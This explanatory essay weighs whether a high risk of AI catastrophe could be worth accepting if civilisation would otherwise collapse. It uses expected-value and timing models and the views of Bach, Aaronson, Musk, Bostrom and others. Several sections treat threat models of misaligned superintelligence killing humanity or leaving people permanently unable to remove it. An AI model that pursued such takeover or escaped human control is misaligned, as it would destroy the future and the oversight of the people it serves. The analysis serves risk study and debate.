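# Can a high risk of AI catastrophe be worth accepting if civilisation would otherwise collapse?

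## The argument, its premises and who makes it

Advanced AI is software that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence usually means software far better than people at it. Some of the people building advanced AI think it could cause human extinction. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, signed a public statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war, as Royle recalls in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026). Most of the dispute since then has been about the size of the risk. But how large a risk is worth taking also depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody built or released the AI in question. A risk of a few per cent looks far too high if civilisation would otherwise carry on safely, but a much higher risk might be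 worth accepting for the chance of rescue if climate change, war or slow decline will cause civilisation to collapse anyway.

Set out in full, that second line of thought has five premises:

1. Without advanced AI, civilisation will almost certainly collapse.
2. Advanced AI that goes well would prevent the collapse.
3. AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe than civilisation is to collapse without it.
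4. The collapse and the AI catastrophe would be about equally bad.
5. There is no third option, such as a different remedy, a safer kind of AI, or building the same AI later.

If all five hold, building the AI is the better gamble, even at odds that nobody would accept in ordinary life.

### Expected value, collapse and extinction

The phrase "better gamble" relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025), a mathematical statistician and a critic of the AI companies, calculates that a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. He does not treat that number as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities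 by enormous stakes. This worry mostly doesn't apply to the collapse argument, because its probabilities are large.

Whether building AI is the better choice depends on how bad a collapse would be, as well as how likely it is. In an invented example, civilisation has a 90% chance of collapsing by 2100 without AI. Building AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, but AI that goes well removes the danger of collapse. If either disaster counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 90 without AI and 20 with it, which favours building. If survivors would rebuild after a collapse, so that it counts as a loss of only 10, the expected loss without AI falls to 9 while the loss with AI stays at 20, which favours not building even though the probabilities are the same.

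*Collapse* is a lasting loss of most of the world's population, institutions or productive capacity, which some people survive. *Extinction* is the death of every human being. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. An *AI catastrophe* is an existential catastrophe that AI causes. A collapse is also an existential catastrophe if people never recover from it, but not if they recover after a few hard centuries.

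How much worse extinction is than collapse depends on how much weight future people get. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. If that number replaces the present population, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Häggström now regards future generations as an impractical detour, because an AI that kills everyone alive is bad enough to settle the matter for him. But future generations are harder to leave out when the alternative is a collapse that also kills billions. If only the living count, a very deadly collapse is nearly as bad as extinction, and the fourth premise looks reasonable. The premise looks badly wrong if future people also count and survivors have a fair chance of recovery.

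### Joscha Bach: "per default, we are dead"

The cognitive scientist and AI researcher Joscha Bach comes closest to holding the whole argument. In late May 2025 he told an audience at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness that he was "much more afraid that we don't build AI than that we build it", according to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach*. He named climate change, super-volcanoes and humanity's inability to act for its survival as more likely killers than a runaway algorithm.

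Bach had explained his reasons at greater length in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He compared humanity to locusts in their swarming phase. Technology has very quickly increased the population from a few hundred million to several billion, and he sees no way to make our present mode of life stable. He argued that restraint never spreads, because any group that restrains itself loses ground to groups that do not, and he concluded that "per default, we are dead". He thinks AI would help because world leaders cannot plan when the world changes faster than their forecasts, whereas people with capable AI could each see how their decisions would affect everyone else and act more coherently as a species. This assumes that people who foresee a shared disaster will stop competing, but by his own locust analogy, foresight alone would not be enough.

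When his interviewer pressed him on what "dead" meant, Bach said he meant technological civilisation, with its peace and abundant food, more than the species itself. The interviewer also asked whether half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI. Bach replied, "I cannot put any numbers on this".

The claim that collapse is nearly certain supports very little without a probability and a date. Bach claimed in the 2025 talk that *over a long enough time span* something is certain to cause human extinction. That is true of almost any danger that never goes away. For example, a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to about 1% over a decade, 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.9% over ten thousand. A person who accepts those figures can call extinction practically certain and still think that waiting ten years for safer AI would add about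 one percentage point of risk. The argument favours building AI soon only if collapse is nearly certain soon, and Bach has not claimed that.

He also does not accept a *high* AI risk. In the interview he said it was possible, but not very likely, that AI would wipe out humanity in a hostile act. He also minds the end of humanity less than most people do, because he expects smarter species to follow ours whatever happens and thinks it would be unethical to lock the planet into its present state. He would therefore lose less than most people if humanity were replaced by minds they would be glad to have as successors. Someone who thinks the AI risk is large, or who wants human beings in particular to go on living, would need further argument to reach his conclusion.

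### Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter

In February 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, gave the best-known number in this debate, which readers have often misunderstood. His post *Should GPT exist?* defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. The benefit in this definition is knowledge, not rescue from collapse, although elsewhere in the post he describes a long-standing pessimism about climate change, war and liberal democracy, and a wish to see whether AI could help.

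Two weeks later, Aaronson took fuller account of the other threats in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He wrote that even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, from nuclear war, runaway climate change, ecosystem collapse or something else. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

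Häggström treats these two posts as one argument. He presents the Faust parameter as the extinction risk at which Aaronson would still let AI development continue because of the other threats. This fairly reconstructs Aaronson's outlook, but Aaronson did not derive the 2% he would accept from the dangers he feared. His estimates also give the collapse argument little support. If AI is about as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, survival alone gives little reason to build it, and the case must rest mostly on curiosity and the technology's ordinary benefits.

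Aaronson's better contribution is a historical example of the harm that refusing a technology can do. Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure that they were saving the world. In his telling, they made reactors so expensive that societies burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped cause the present climate crisis. Even a reader who disputes this history can accept that not building a technology is also a choice with consequences. But the example does not show that refusing AI would be ruinous.

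Häggström observes that a company which accepts a 2% risk of catastrophe for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will its competitors. If each release independently carried that risk, the chance of survival would fall below 50% by the thirty-fifth release. Anyone who states an acceptable risk therefore has to say whether it covers one product or AI development as a whole.

### Elon Musk and the developers who build anyway

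Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, gives a much higher figure. Windows Central reported that at the Abundance Summit in March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20% and said the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. He repeated the range that October, this time as the chance that AI "goes bad", while he was raising billions of dollars for xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI*).

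Musk's reasons have little to do with collapse. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked him about the figure in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he replied that even if a stop button existed, people probably should not press it, because the most likely result is "incredible abundance for all". He mentioned nuclear war only as something that might prevent that abundance. A year earlier he had said that he would want to be around to see AI even if it turned out badly for humanity, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity he* (2025), which is closer to Aaronson's curiosity than to Bach's fear. The only ruin he predicts without AI is the bankruptcy of the United States, which he says is certain unless AI and robotics rescue its economy. Ma (2026) sets this claim beside a budget watchdog's warning that some form of crisis is "almost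 inevitable" without a change of course. Government bankruptcy would be serious, but far less severe than losing most of the world's population or productive capacity.

Other developers also acknowledge a risk and keep building AI. Royle quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind saying only that the odds of extinction are "not zero". In the remarks Royle quotes, neither argues that civilisation is doomed without AI. The full five-premise argument therefore combines views from different people. Bach thinks civilisation is doomed without AI and Musk thinks the risk from AI is high, but neither holds both views.

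### Those who would stop, and those who would wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want AI development halted. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, summarises their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that the present path will almost certainly end in human extinction. If that estimate is right, the collapse argument fails even if civilisation would collapse without AI. Someone choosing between near-certain collapse and near-certain extinction should choose collapse, because some people would survive it.

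They also think governments can do something other than gamble. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares argues that the United States, China and other countries should act together to stop superintelligence. Kat Woods, who campaigns on AI safety, took a milder position on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that she is not against ever building it but wants the world to wait until people know how to do so safely. Waiting is the hardest alternative for defenders of the collapse argument to rule out, because it gives up the benefits of superintelligence only during the delay.

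Bach tries to rule out delay. He asked his interviewer whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it, and argued that slower work on cars would have produced later cars, not safer ones. But cars became safer because people survived crashes and studied them. After an AI catastrophe of the kind at issue, nobody would be able to write new regulations. Musk prefers a safeguard between stopping and simply going ahead. Fortune reports that he wants the leading companies to hold a call about safety every few weeks and to review one another's models before release, with government stepping in only if a company ignores a problem.

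Häggström also raises an objection about consent, which an expected-value calculation cannot settle. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström concedes that giving every person on Earth a veto would rule out any large project, so he calls for democratic consent from an informed public. If civilisation would otherwise collapse, the case for taking a risk would be much stronger than the driver's, but the people taking it would still have no right to decide alone.

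### Two other baselines

People who defend the gamble often shift from collapse to other claims about what happens without AI, such as that everyone now alive will die of age or disease anyway. Unlike collapse, this is nearly certain, and it will happen within roughly a century. Bostrom starts from this claim when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient, and Bach uses it in the 2023 interview when he says that even a person with the best of luck ends in old age, pain and death. But extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would leave no children, institutions or future behind. Mortality can therefore justify a high AI risk mainly to people who hold a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Musk takes the argument further. Asked about his 10 to 20%, he answered that "in the long run, we're all dead" and went on to the heat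 death of the universe, and Minton Beddoes pointed out that ten years is not very long.

The other claim is that a rival will build the AI regardless. Musk says he could not stop it if he wanted to. Bach calls its arrival "pretty much certain" and thinks people can influence only who builds it and how. This may be a good reason for one company to stay in the race, because its withdrawal would not remove the danger. But it gives companies and governments as a group no reason to prefer racing to stopping, and Soares addresses his proposal to governments acting together.

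The claim that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does also fits badly with the fear that civilisation would collapse without it. If the claim is true, a future without advanced AI isn't possible, so the dangers of that future can't justify the risk of building it. Bach expresses both views in the same interview.

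## The expected-value comparison and its break-even point

The collapse argument had a numerical form years before the present AI boom. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, asked readers to imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that is intelligent across many subjects as people are. It has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Should anyone launch it? Baum replied that it would depend on the details. For an expected-value calculation, four details are enough:

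- The *collapse probability*, c, is the chance that civilisation collapses by a stated date if nobody builds the AI.
- The *AI risk*, p, is the chance that building the AI causes an AI catastrophe.
- *Efficacy*, e, is the share of the collapse probability that AI removes if it goes well.
- The *severity ratio*, s, is the loss from collapse divided by the loss from AI catastrophe, so that 1 means the two are equally bad.

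### Deriving the break-even risk

Let a future in which civilisation survives intact have a value of 1, and an AI catastrophe a value of 0. A collapse then has a value of 1 − s, where s is the share of value lost in the collapse.

Without AI, the collapse has probability c and costs s, so the expected value is

1 − cs.

With AI, there is a probability p of ending up with nothing. If AI goes well, which has probability 1 − p, the remaining chance of collapse is c(1 − e). The expected value is

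(1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e)s).

Building the AI is better when the second expression is larger than the first, which rearranges to

p < ces / (1 − c(1 − e)s).

The right-hand side is the *break-even risk*, the highest AI risk at which building is no worse than the baseline. The calculation assumes a single choice with no option to wait, and it counts preventing collapse as AI's only benefit.

In Baum's example everyone dies in either disaster, so s is 1. If AGI removed every other threat, the break-even risk would be 60% and the 50% gamble would be worth taking. If AGI removed only half the danger from those threats, the break-even risk would fall to 43% and the same gamble would be a mistake. The gamble would break even if AGI removed two-thirds of that danger.

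The table gives the break-even risk for a near-certain collapse and for an unlikely one.

| Collapse probability (c) | Severity ratio (s) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 95% | 90% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 19% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

### When a weak remedy is enough

Bach's phrase "per default, we are dead" suggests the case in the top row. If a collapse as bad as extinction is 95% likely, building AI puts only a 5% chance of survival at risk. AI that removed a tenth of the collapse probability would raise that chance to 14.5% if it went well, so someone who accepts these inputs has no arithmetical reason to refuse a risk of AI catastrophe below about 66%. To justify a 20% risk, AI would have to remove only a little over 1% of the collapse probability.

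But if AI would remove only a little of the danger, the break-even risk depends heavily on how likely collapse is. For AI that removes a tenth of the danger, the break-even risk is 66% if collapse is 95% likely, but 29% if collapse is 80% likely. Bach would not put a number on his forecast, and "almost certain" could mean 80% or 95%.

The second row describes a collapse that is just as likely but does a fifth of the damage, for example because survivors would probably rebuild. The expected value without AI is now 0.81 instead of 0.05, so there is much more to lose. AI that removes a tenth of the danger raises the value to only 0.83, and a 2.3% risk of catastrophe cancels the gain.

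The letters c and s appear in the formula only as the product cs, the expected loss from collapse. A certain collapse with a severity ratio of 0.2 therefore justifies the same AI risk as a one-in-five chance of extinction. If collapse is no worse than AI catastrophe, the break-even risk never exceeds cs, however good the AI is. For example, if AI has a 10 to 20% chance of ending humanity, as Musk estimates, and collapse is 95% likely, even a perfect remedy is worth the risk only if collapse is at least 11 to 21% as bad as extinction.

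Baum makes a similar point about cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped people from replacing them, temperatures would rise rapidly just when society was least able to cope. He thinks it quite plausible that civilisation could endure ordinary global warming but not this sudden warming. In that case, he argues, it may be best to do without the particles, however painful the warming and however unlikely the interruption. Expected value doesn't justify disregarding how unlikely the interruption is, because a low severity ratio greatly lowers the acceptable risk but not to zero. If enduring the warming were even 1% as bad as losing civilisation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of interruption would be worth accepting.

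### Why the two moral views disagree about severity

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about s. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why. The paper's version has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, the middle outcome causes 80% of the loss that extinction would, so s is about 0.8.

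An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, so nearly all of the loss from extinction lies in the lives that never happen. Häggström cites an estimate of 10 million billion future lives. If recovery were certain, 6.4 billion deaths would be less than a millionth of the loss from extinction, so s depends almost entirely on whether the survivors recover. If they had a 10% chance of never recovering, and otherwise got back a future 5% worse than the one they lost, s would be 0.145. If AI halved a 95% chance of that collapse, this would justify an AI risk of at most 7%.

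*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates the immediate severity of a catastrophe caused by AI from its effect on humanity's future. The chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it would lead to permanent loss. Vivid descriptions of a collapse are evidence only about its immediate severity, but on the impersonal view most of s depends on the collapse's effect on humanity's future.

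*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much of humanity's long-run potential a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would destroy. One version of its model, which draws partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, gives a range of 1 to 90%, with a median of about 9%. The other version, with inputs from Sandberg, gives a range of 5 to 10%, with a median of about 7%. An expected-value calculation needs the average, which the long upper tail raises to somewhere near 20% in the survey version. These estimates are judgements by a small community, not measurements, but they are far below 100%. If s is 0.07, then even if collapse were certain and AI were certain to prevent it, the highest AI risk worth accepting would be 7%.

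Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public which gap between their three outcomes was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the first gap implies an s above 0.5. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 77% chose the first gap. When the researchers described a very long and happy future for any survivors, 77% chose the second. Among American participants, the share choosing the second gap rose from 19% to 67%.

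The experiment suggests that how bad many people think a catastrophe is depends on what they have been asked to think about, though it cannot show which answer is right. Someone who pictures billions of deaths will find it quite natural to accept the fourth premise of the collapse argument, that collapse and AI catastrophe are about equally bad. The same person may reject it after thinking about the centuries that follow.

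On a person-affecting view, the severity ratio s can be well below 1 if the collapse comes late, because many people now alive will have died before then. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left and, for simplicity, that their yearly death rate is constant. Only about 15% of their remaining years of life then fall more than 75 years from now. If a collapse at that point killed 80% of people, the present population would lose about 12% as many years of life as in an immediate extinction. That makes s about 0.12, which is close to the figures that the impersonal view produces. People who count only those now alive can therefore use collapse to justify a large AI risk only if they expect the collapse within a few decades.

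People may have reasons other than collapse to accept a high risk of AI catastrophe. Bostrom calculates that people now alive would gain life expectancy from superintelligence at any risk of annihilation below 97%, because they might live much longer, but his calculation does not involve collapse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also finds that accepting risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

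Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom gets his result by leaving out future generations. He adds that many living people care about those generations, so even a calculation about the interests of the living should include that concern. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, defends the approach by arguing that the person-affecting view can deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories share influence over a decision, even if it is not the whole truth.

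The effect of such a compromise is easy to calculate if AI catastrophe is an equal loss under each theory. Suppose one theory puts s at 0.8, the other puts it at 0.1, and they have equal weight. With a 95% chance of collapse and AI that halves it, the highest acceptable AI risk is 61% under the first theory alone, 5% under the second alone, and 27% under the two combined. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely determines how much AI risk is acceptable.

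### If the AI catastrophe is only partial

An AI disaster might not destroy everything. The formula covers this case because s is the loss from collapse divided by the loss from the AI disaster. If collapse would destroy 20% of the value of an intact future, s is 0.2 when the AI disaster would destroy all of it and 0.4 when it would destroy half. For a 95% chance of collapse and a perfect remedy, the break-even risk therefore doubles from 19% to 38%. If the AI disaster were milder than the collapse, s would be greater than 1, and even a certain AI disaster could be better than risking collapse.

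Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might not kill everybody, so he suggests treating the AI risk as the expected share of people who die. He thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could then plausibly be as high as 100%. This assumes that survivors of a failed launch would have the same very long lives as people after a successful one, which an AI that had just killed a large part of humanity might not provide.

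The number of survivors also matters less on the impersonal view. If eight billion people lived on under an AI they could never remove, the death toll would be zero, but humanity might still have lost most of its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people could also permanently lose meaningful control of their future through gradual institutional change, without any single catastrophe. Discounting the loss because people survive is reasonable only if they or their descendants could recover control.

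### If AI makes collapse more likely

Even AI that goes well could make collapse more likely, rather than less likely as assumed so far. Its efficacy would then be negative. Suppose collapse has a 50% probability and is as bad as extinction, and AI raises that probability to 60%. The expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.4 even with no chance of an AI catastrophe, so no AI risk is worth accepting.

According to Bostrom, systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous by helping more people produce bioweapons, making large swarms of autonomous drones possible, disrupting politics, or raising the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. We would have to subtract the risk these systems add from the risk AI later removes. If AI removed half of a 50% collapse probability but the race to build it added 20 percentage points, efficacy would be only 0.1, and the break-even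 risk (with s at 1) would fall from 33% to 9%.

Once the near-AGI systems exist, the same dangers have the opposite effect, because they are now part of the baseline and strengthen the case for launching something that could control them. A government deciding whether to allow the race may therefore reach a different conclusion from a company deciding whether to release a finished system, even if both consider the same facts.

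*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues more generally that even a well-aligned superintelligence might create existential risks, because a generally intelligent agent can change the world faster than it can predict the results. This follows only if general intelligence tends to shorten the survival of the species that have it, and humans are the main example. The argument is a reason to doubt that e is close to 1, but it is weak evidence that e is below 0.

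AI can't make a near-certain collapse much more likely. If collapse already has a 95% probability, AI can raise that by at most five percentage points. But it could still bring the collapse forward by decades, which a calculation that ignores timing leaves out.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) defends AI on the grounds that the world is already dangerous, without claiming that AI would help. It describes a world in which thousands of people, such as molecular biologists, could each end civilisation. A superintelligence would be one more such threat. Even if it were a hundred times as dangerous as a biologist, adding it to a world with 3,000 biologists would be no riskier than training a hundred more. The conclusion depends on that multiple, since a superintelligence as dangerous as 3,000 biologists would double the hazard. The argument also shows only that the added risk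 is relatively small. If AI would not help prevent collapse, e is zero and so is the break-even risk, which means that even a small added risk is not worth accepting.

### Adding a third option

The fifth premise of the collapse argument is that there are no choices beyond the two compared so far. If there is another remedy for the same collapse, AI has to be better than that remedy, not just better than the baseline.

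For example, if AI would halve a 95% chance of a collapse as bad as extinction, its break-even risk is 90%. Now suppose that a safe remedy would also halve that chance. If people can have only one of the two, no AI risk is worth accepting, because the safe remedy reduces the chance of collapse by the same amount. If they can have both, AI would halve only the 47.5% chance that remains after the remedy, and its break-even risk falls to 31%.

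Resilient foods, the subject of Denkenberger and colleagues' paper, are a remedy of this kind. Smoke from burning cities after a full-scale nuclear war could block the sun for five to ten years, and most of the survivors might starve. Some foods need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms, seaweed that tolerates dim light, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Planning and research for these foods would cost $10 million to $190 million across the two versions of the model. This work would remove 3 to 90% of the war's long-run damage in the survey version, and 10 to 50% in Sandberg's version. Because c and s matter only as a product, halving the damage from a war is worth as much here as halving the chance of it.

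The published abstract of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* reports about 84% confidence, in the survey version, that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on such foods is more cost-effective than spending on AGI safety. This compares two ways of making the world safer, so it cannot show that resilient foods are better than building AGI. But the result makes it hard to claim that nothing else is worth trying before building AGI.

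Other remedies deal with different causes of collapse or with recovery itself. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* considers preparations for a solar storm or cyber attack that shuts down the power supply, such as going back to animals for farming and transport. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, treats the extent and speed of recovery as something people can plan for. It suggests "recovery kits" of essential knowledge and vaults that preserve seeds and other biological material. These would make a collapse less severe but no less likely. How well they would work is unknown, since nobody has used such a kit or vault to rebuild an industrial society.

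Baum argues that desperate circumstances make launching a dangerous AGI more tempting, so cutting emissions and reducing poverty also reduce that temptation. For the same reason, he would pursue clean technology and fusion power, which bring large benefits without a comparable risk of catastrophe.

Defenders of the gamble can fairly say that each of these remedies covers only part of the problem. Stocks of mushroom spawn would not help in a pandemic or a slow political decline, but a superintelligence might help with all of them. If nuclear winter made up a third of the expected loss from collapse and resilient foods removed half of that third, the break-even risk in the example above would fall from 90% to 66%, which is still very high. If s were 0.2, it would fall from about 10% to 9%. One narrow remedy therefore changes the answer only slightly, and a third option would have to remove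 most of the danger to defeat the argument by itself. Launching the same AI later, after more work on its safety, comes closest.

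## When to take the risk, and how rivals change the answer

Launching the same AI later is worth considering because delay affects the risks of collapse and AI catastrophe differently. War and climate change are *state risks*, which add up for as long as a situation lasts. The release of a superintelligent AI is a *transition risk*, also called a step risk, which people face once, when they take the step. Bostrom set out this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risks with an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. State risks therefore give people a reason to hurry. A transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to delay, because the best timing depends on whether the step gets safer in the meantime.

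Some dangers are both one-off and lasting. Inventing nuclear weapons was a single step, but it left a risk of nuclear war that has lasted ever since. AI could also leave a lasting risk if people had to live with dangerous systems after its release. The simplest models assume that a successful release ends the danger.

### Binder's rule for waiting

Binder's 2021 model turns the distinction into a rule. Let h be the *background hazard*, the yearly rate at which extinction threatens while the AI is not in use. The chance of surviving t years of waiting is then exp(−ht), where exp is the exponential function. Let p be the AI risk if people release the AI now, and suppose that safety research lowers p by a constant proportion k each year. The chance that humanity survives the wait and the release goes well is

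exp(−ht) × (1 − p), with p falling as t grows.

A short extra wait reduces the AI risk at a yearly rate of kp. It also exposes humanity to the hazard, which costs h(1 − p), because a disaster during the wait destroys only the chance of success that was left. Waiting is worthwhile as long as kp is larger than h(1 − p). The best moment to release comes when the two are equal, which gives

p = h / (h + k).

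If research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. That threshold is much higher if collapse is nearly certain. A 95% chance of collapse within a given number of years corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 3 divided by that number, or about 6% for 50 years.

| Danger without AI | Yearly hazard (h) | s = 1, k = 10% | s = 0.2, k = 10% | s = 1, k = 2% |
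|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 95% within 100 years | 3% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| 95% within 50 years | 6% | 37% | 11% | 75% |
| 95% within 20 years | 15% | 60% | 23% | 88% |

The last three columns give the AI risk at which people should stop waiting. Binder's model covers only extinction. To include a collapse that destroys a share s of the future's value, we can replace h with hs, because a hazard that destroys a fifth of the value each time it strikes reduces expected value a fifth as fast as an equally frequent extinction hazard. This assumes that the survivors could still build the AI afterwards, on the same terms. If successful AI would remove only half the hazard, the effective h also halves, at least for someone who judges the outcome at a fixed distant date.

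Being able to wait makes a large difference, even for someone pessimistic about collapse. In a once-only choice, a 95% chance of a collapse as bad as extinction justified an AI risk of up to 95%, provided that a safe AI would be certain to prevent the collapse. If that 95% chance applies to the next 50 years and research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to 37%. If the AI risk is 80% today, releasing the AI now gives a 20% chance of survival, while waiting about seven and a half years gives 40%, after accounting for the chance of collapse during the wait.

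But a pessimist can't wait long. Binder derives a limit on the wait that holds however fast research goes. With an AI risk of 50% and a yearly hazard of 6%, waiting more than about 12 years is a mistake even if the AI would by then be perfectly safe, because the chance of surviving the wait would have fallen below 50%. With a hazard of 0.1%, the limit is nearly 700 years. Binder also notes that if the hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so any gamble is better than never releasing the AI. Like Bach's argument, this doesn't show that the gamble should be taken soon.

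Much therefore depends on k, which can be estimated only from the record of safety research. Bach's complaint that nothing ever got better through delay amounts to claiming that k is zero. If he were right, waiting would only add hazard, and people should release the AI at once unless catastrophe were certain. The model also considers only survival, whereas Bostrom's 2026 paper counts the years of life that people now alive would lose through a delay.

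### McAleese's comparison with nuclear war and climate change

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, replaces the letters with estimates. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals people want it to have, would lower the risk by about one percentage point. For other dangers he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over a century, which are about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together with natural hazards, these dangers add up to about 0.003% a year.

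A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese concludes that if these were the only dangers besides AI, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without much harm.

Ord counts only disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Someone who expects civilisation to collapse may object to this, but the objection is strong mainly on the person-affecting view, because on the impersonal view those disasters matter most.

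McAleese suggests that a hazard of about 1% a year, the same as the yearly gain from research, would reverse his result. The threshold at the start is actually nearer 2%, because a disaster during the wait destroys only the remaining 50% chance of success. A 95% chance of collapse within a century is a hazard of 3% a year, so if the collapse were as bad as extinction, releasing the AI at once would be right even on McAleese's assumptions about research. If the collapse were a fifth as bad, the effective hazard would be 0.6% a year and waiting would be right.

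McAleese thinks the best argument for hurrying is the danger from other future technologies. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. If these are independent, they come to about 8%, close to the 10% he gives for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from all of them, so if it arrives first, people face only the AI risk, but if it arrives last, they face the other risks as well. McAleese accepts that hurrying could be right if these other risks are greater than the AI risk, or are rising.

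On his own figures they are not great enough. Even if the whole 8% fell within a 50-year wait for safe AI, humanity would have a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 50% if it released the AI at once. The two options become close only when the AI risk has fallen to about Ord's 10%. Further delay could then reduce the AI risk by ten percentage points at most, while the other technologies might add eight points of risk.

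McAleese's estimates are very uncertain, as he acknowledges, and two of his other points complicate the case for delay. Alignment research becomes more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can study the techniques it will use, so a pause that froze those techniques might lower k. Chips would also keep getting cheaper during a delay, which would let more groups build a superintelligence and might make AI riskier. He therefore favours "differential technological development", Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For example, slowing synthetic biology would allow more time for AI safety without adding as much danger from engineered diseases.

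### Thorstad and the value of a short future

Binder treats survival as equally valuable whatever comes after it. But someone who thinks the world is very dangerous should expect any future that AI saves to be short, unless the danger ends. The philosopher David Thorstad explores the implications in *High risk, low reward*.

Thorstad's simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is four centuries at a risk of 20% per century and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. Halving the risk for this century alone is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because halving a higher risk removes more risk but protects a proportionally shorter expected future. Thorstad disputes the view that preventing existential catastrophe has astronomical value, and argues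 that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to hold it.

The same model shows what AI would have to achieve to justify a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose that without AI the risk of extinction is 20% per century for ever, and that people must decide now whether to develop it. If successful AI permanently cut that 20% to 1%, the future would be worth 99 centuries instead of four, and an AI risk of up to 96% would be worth accepting. If AI permanently halved the risk of extinction, the limit would be 56%. If it removed only this century's danger, the limit would be 20%. So AI that solves climate change but leaves people just as likely to die out from something else can't justify a very high risk.

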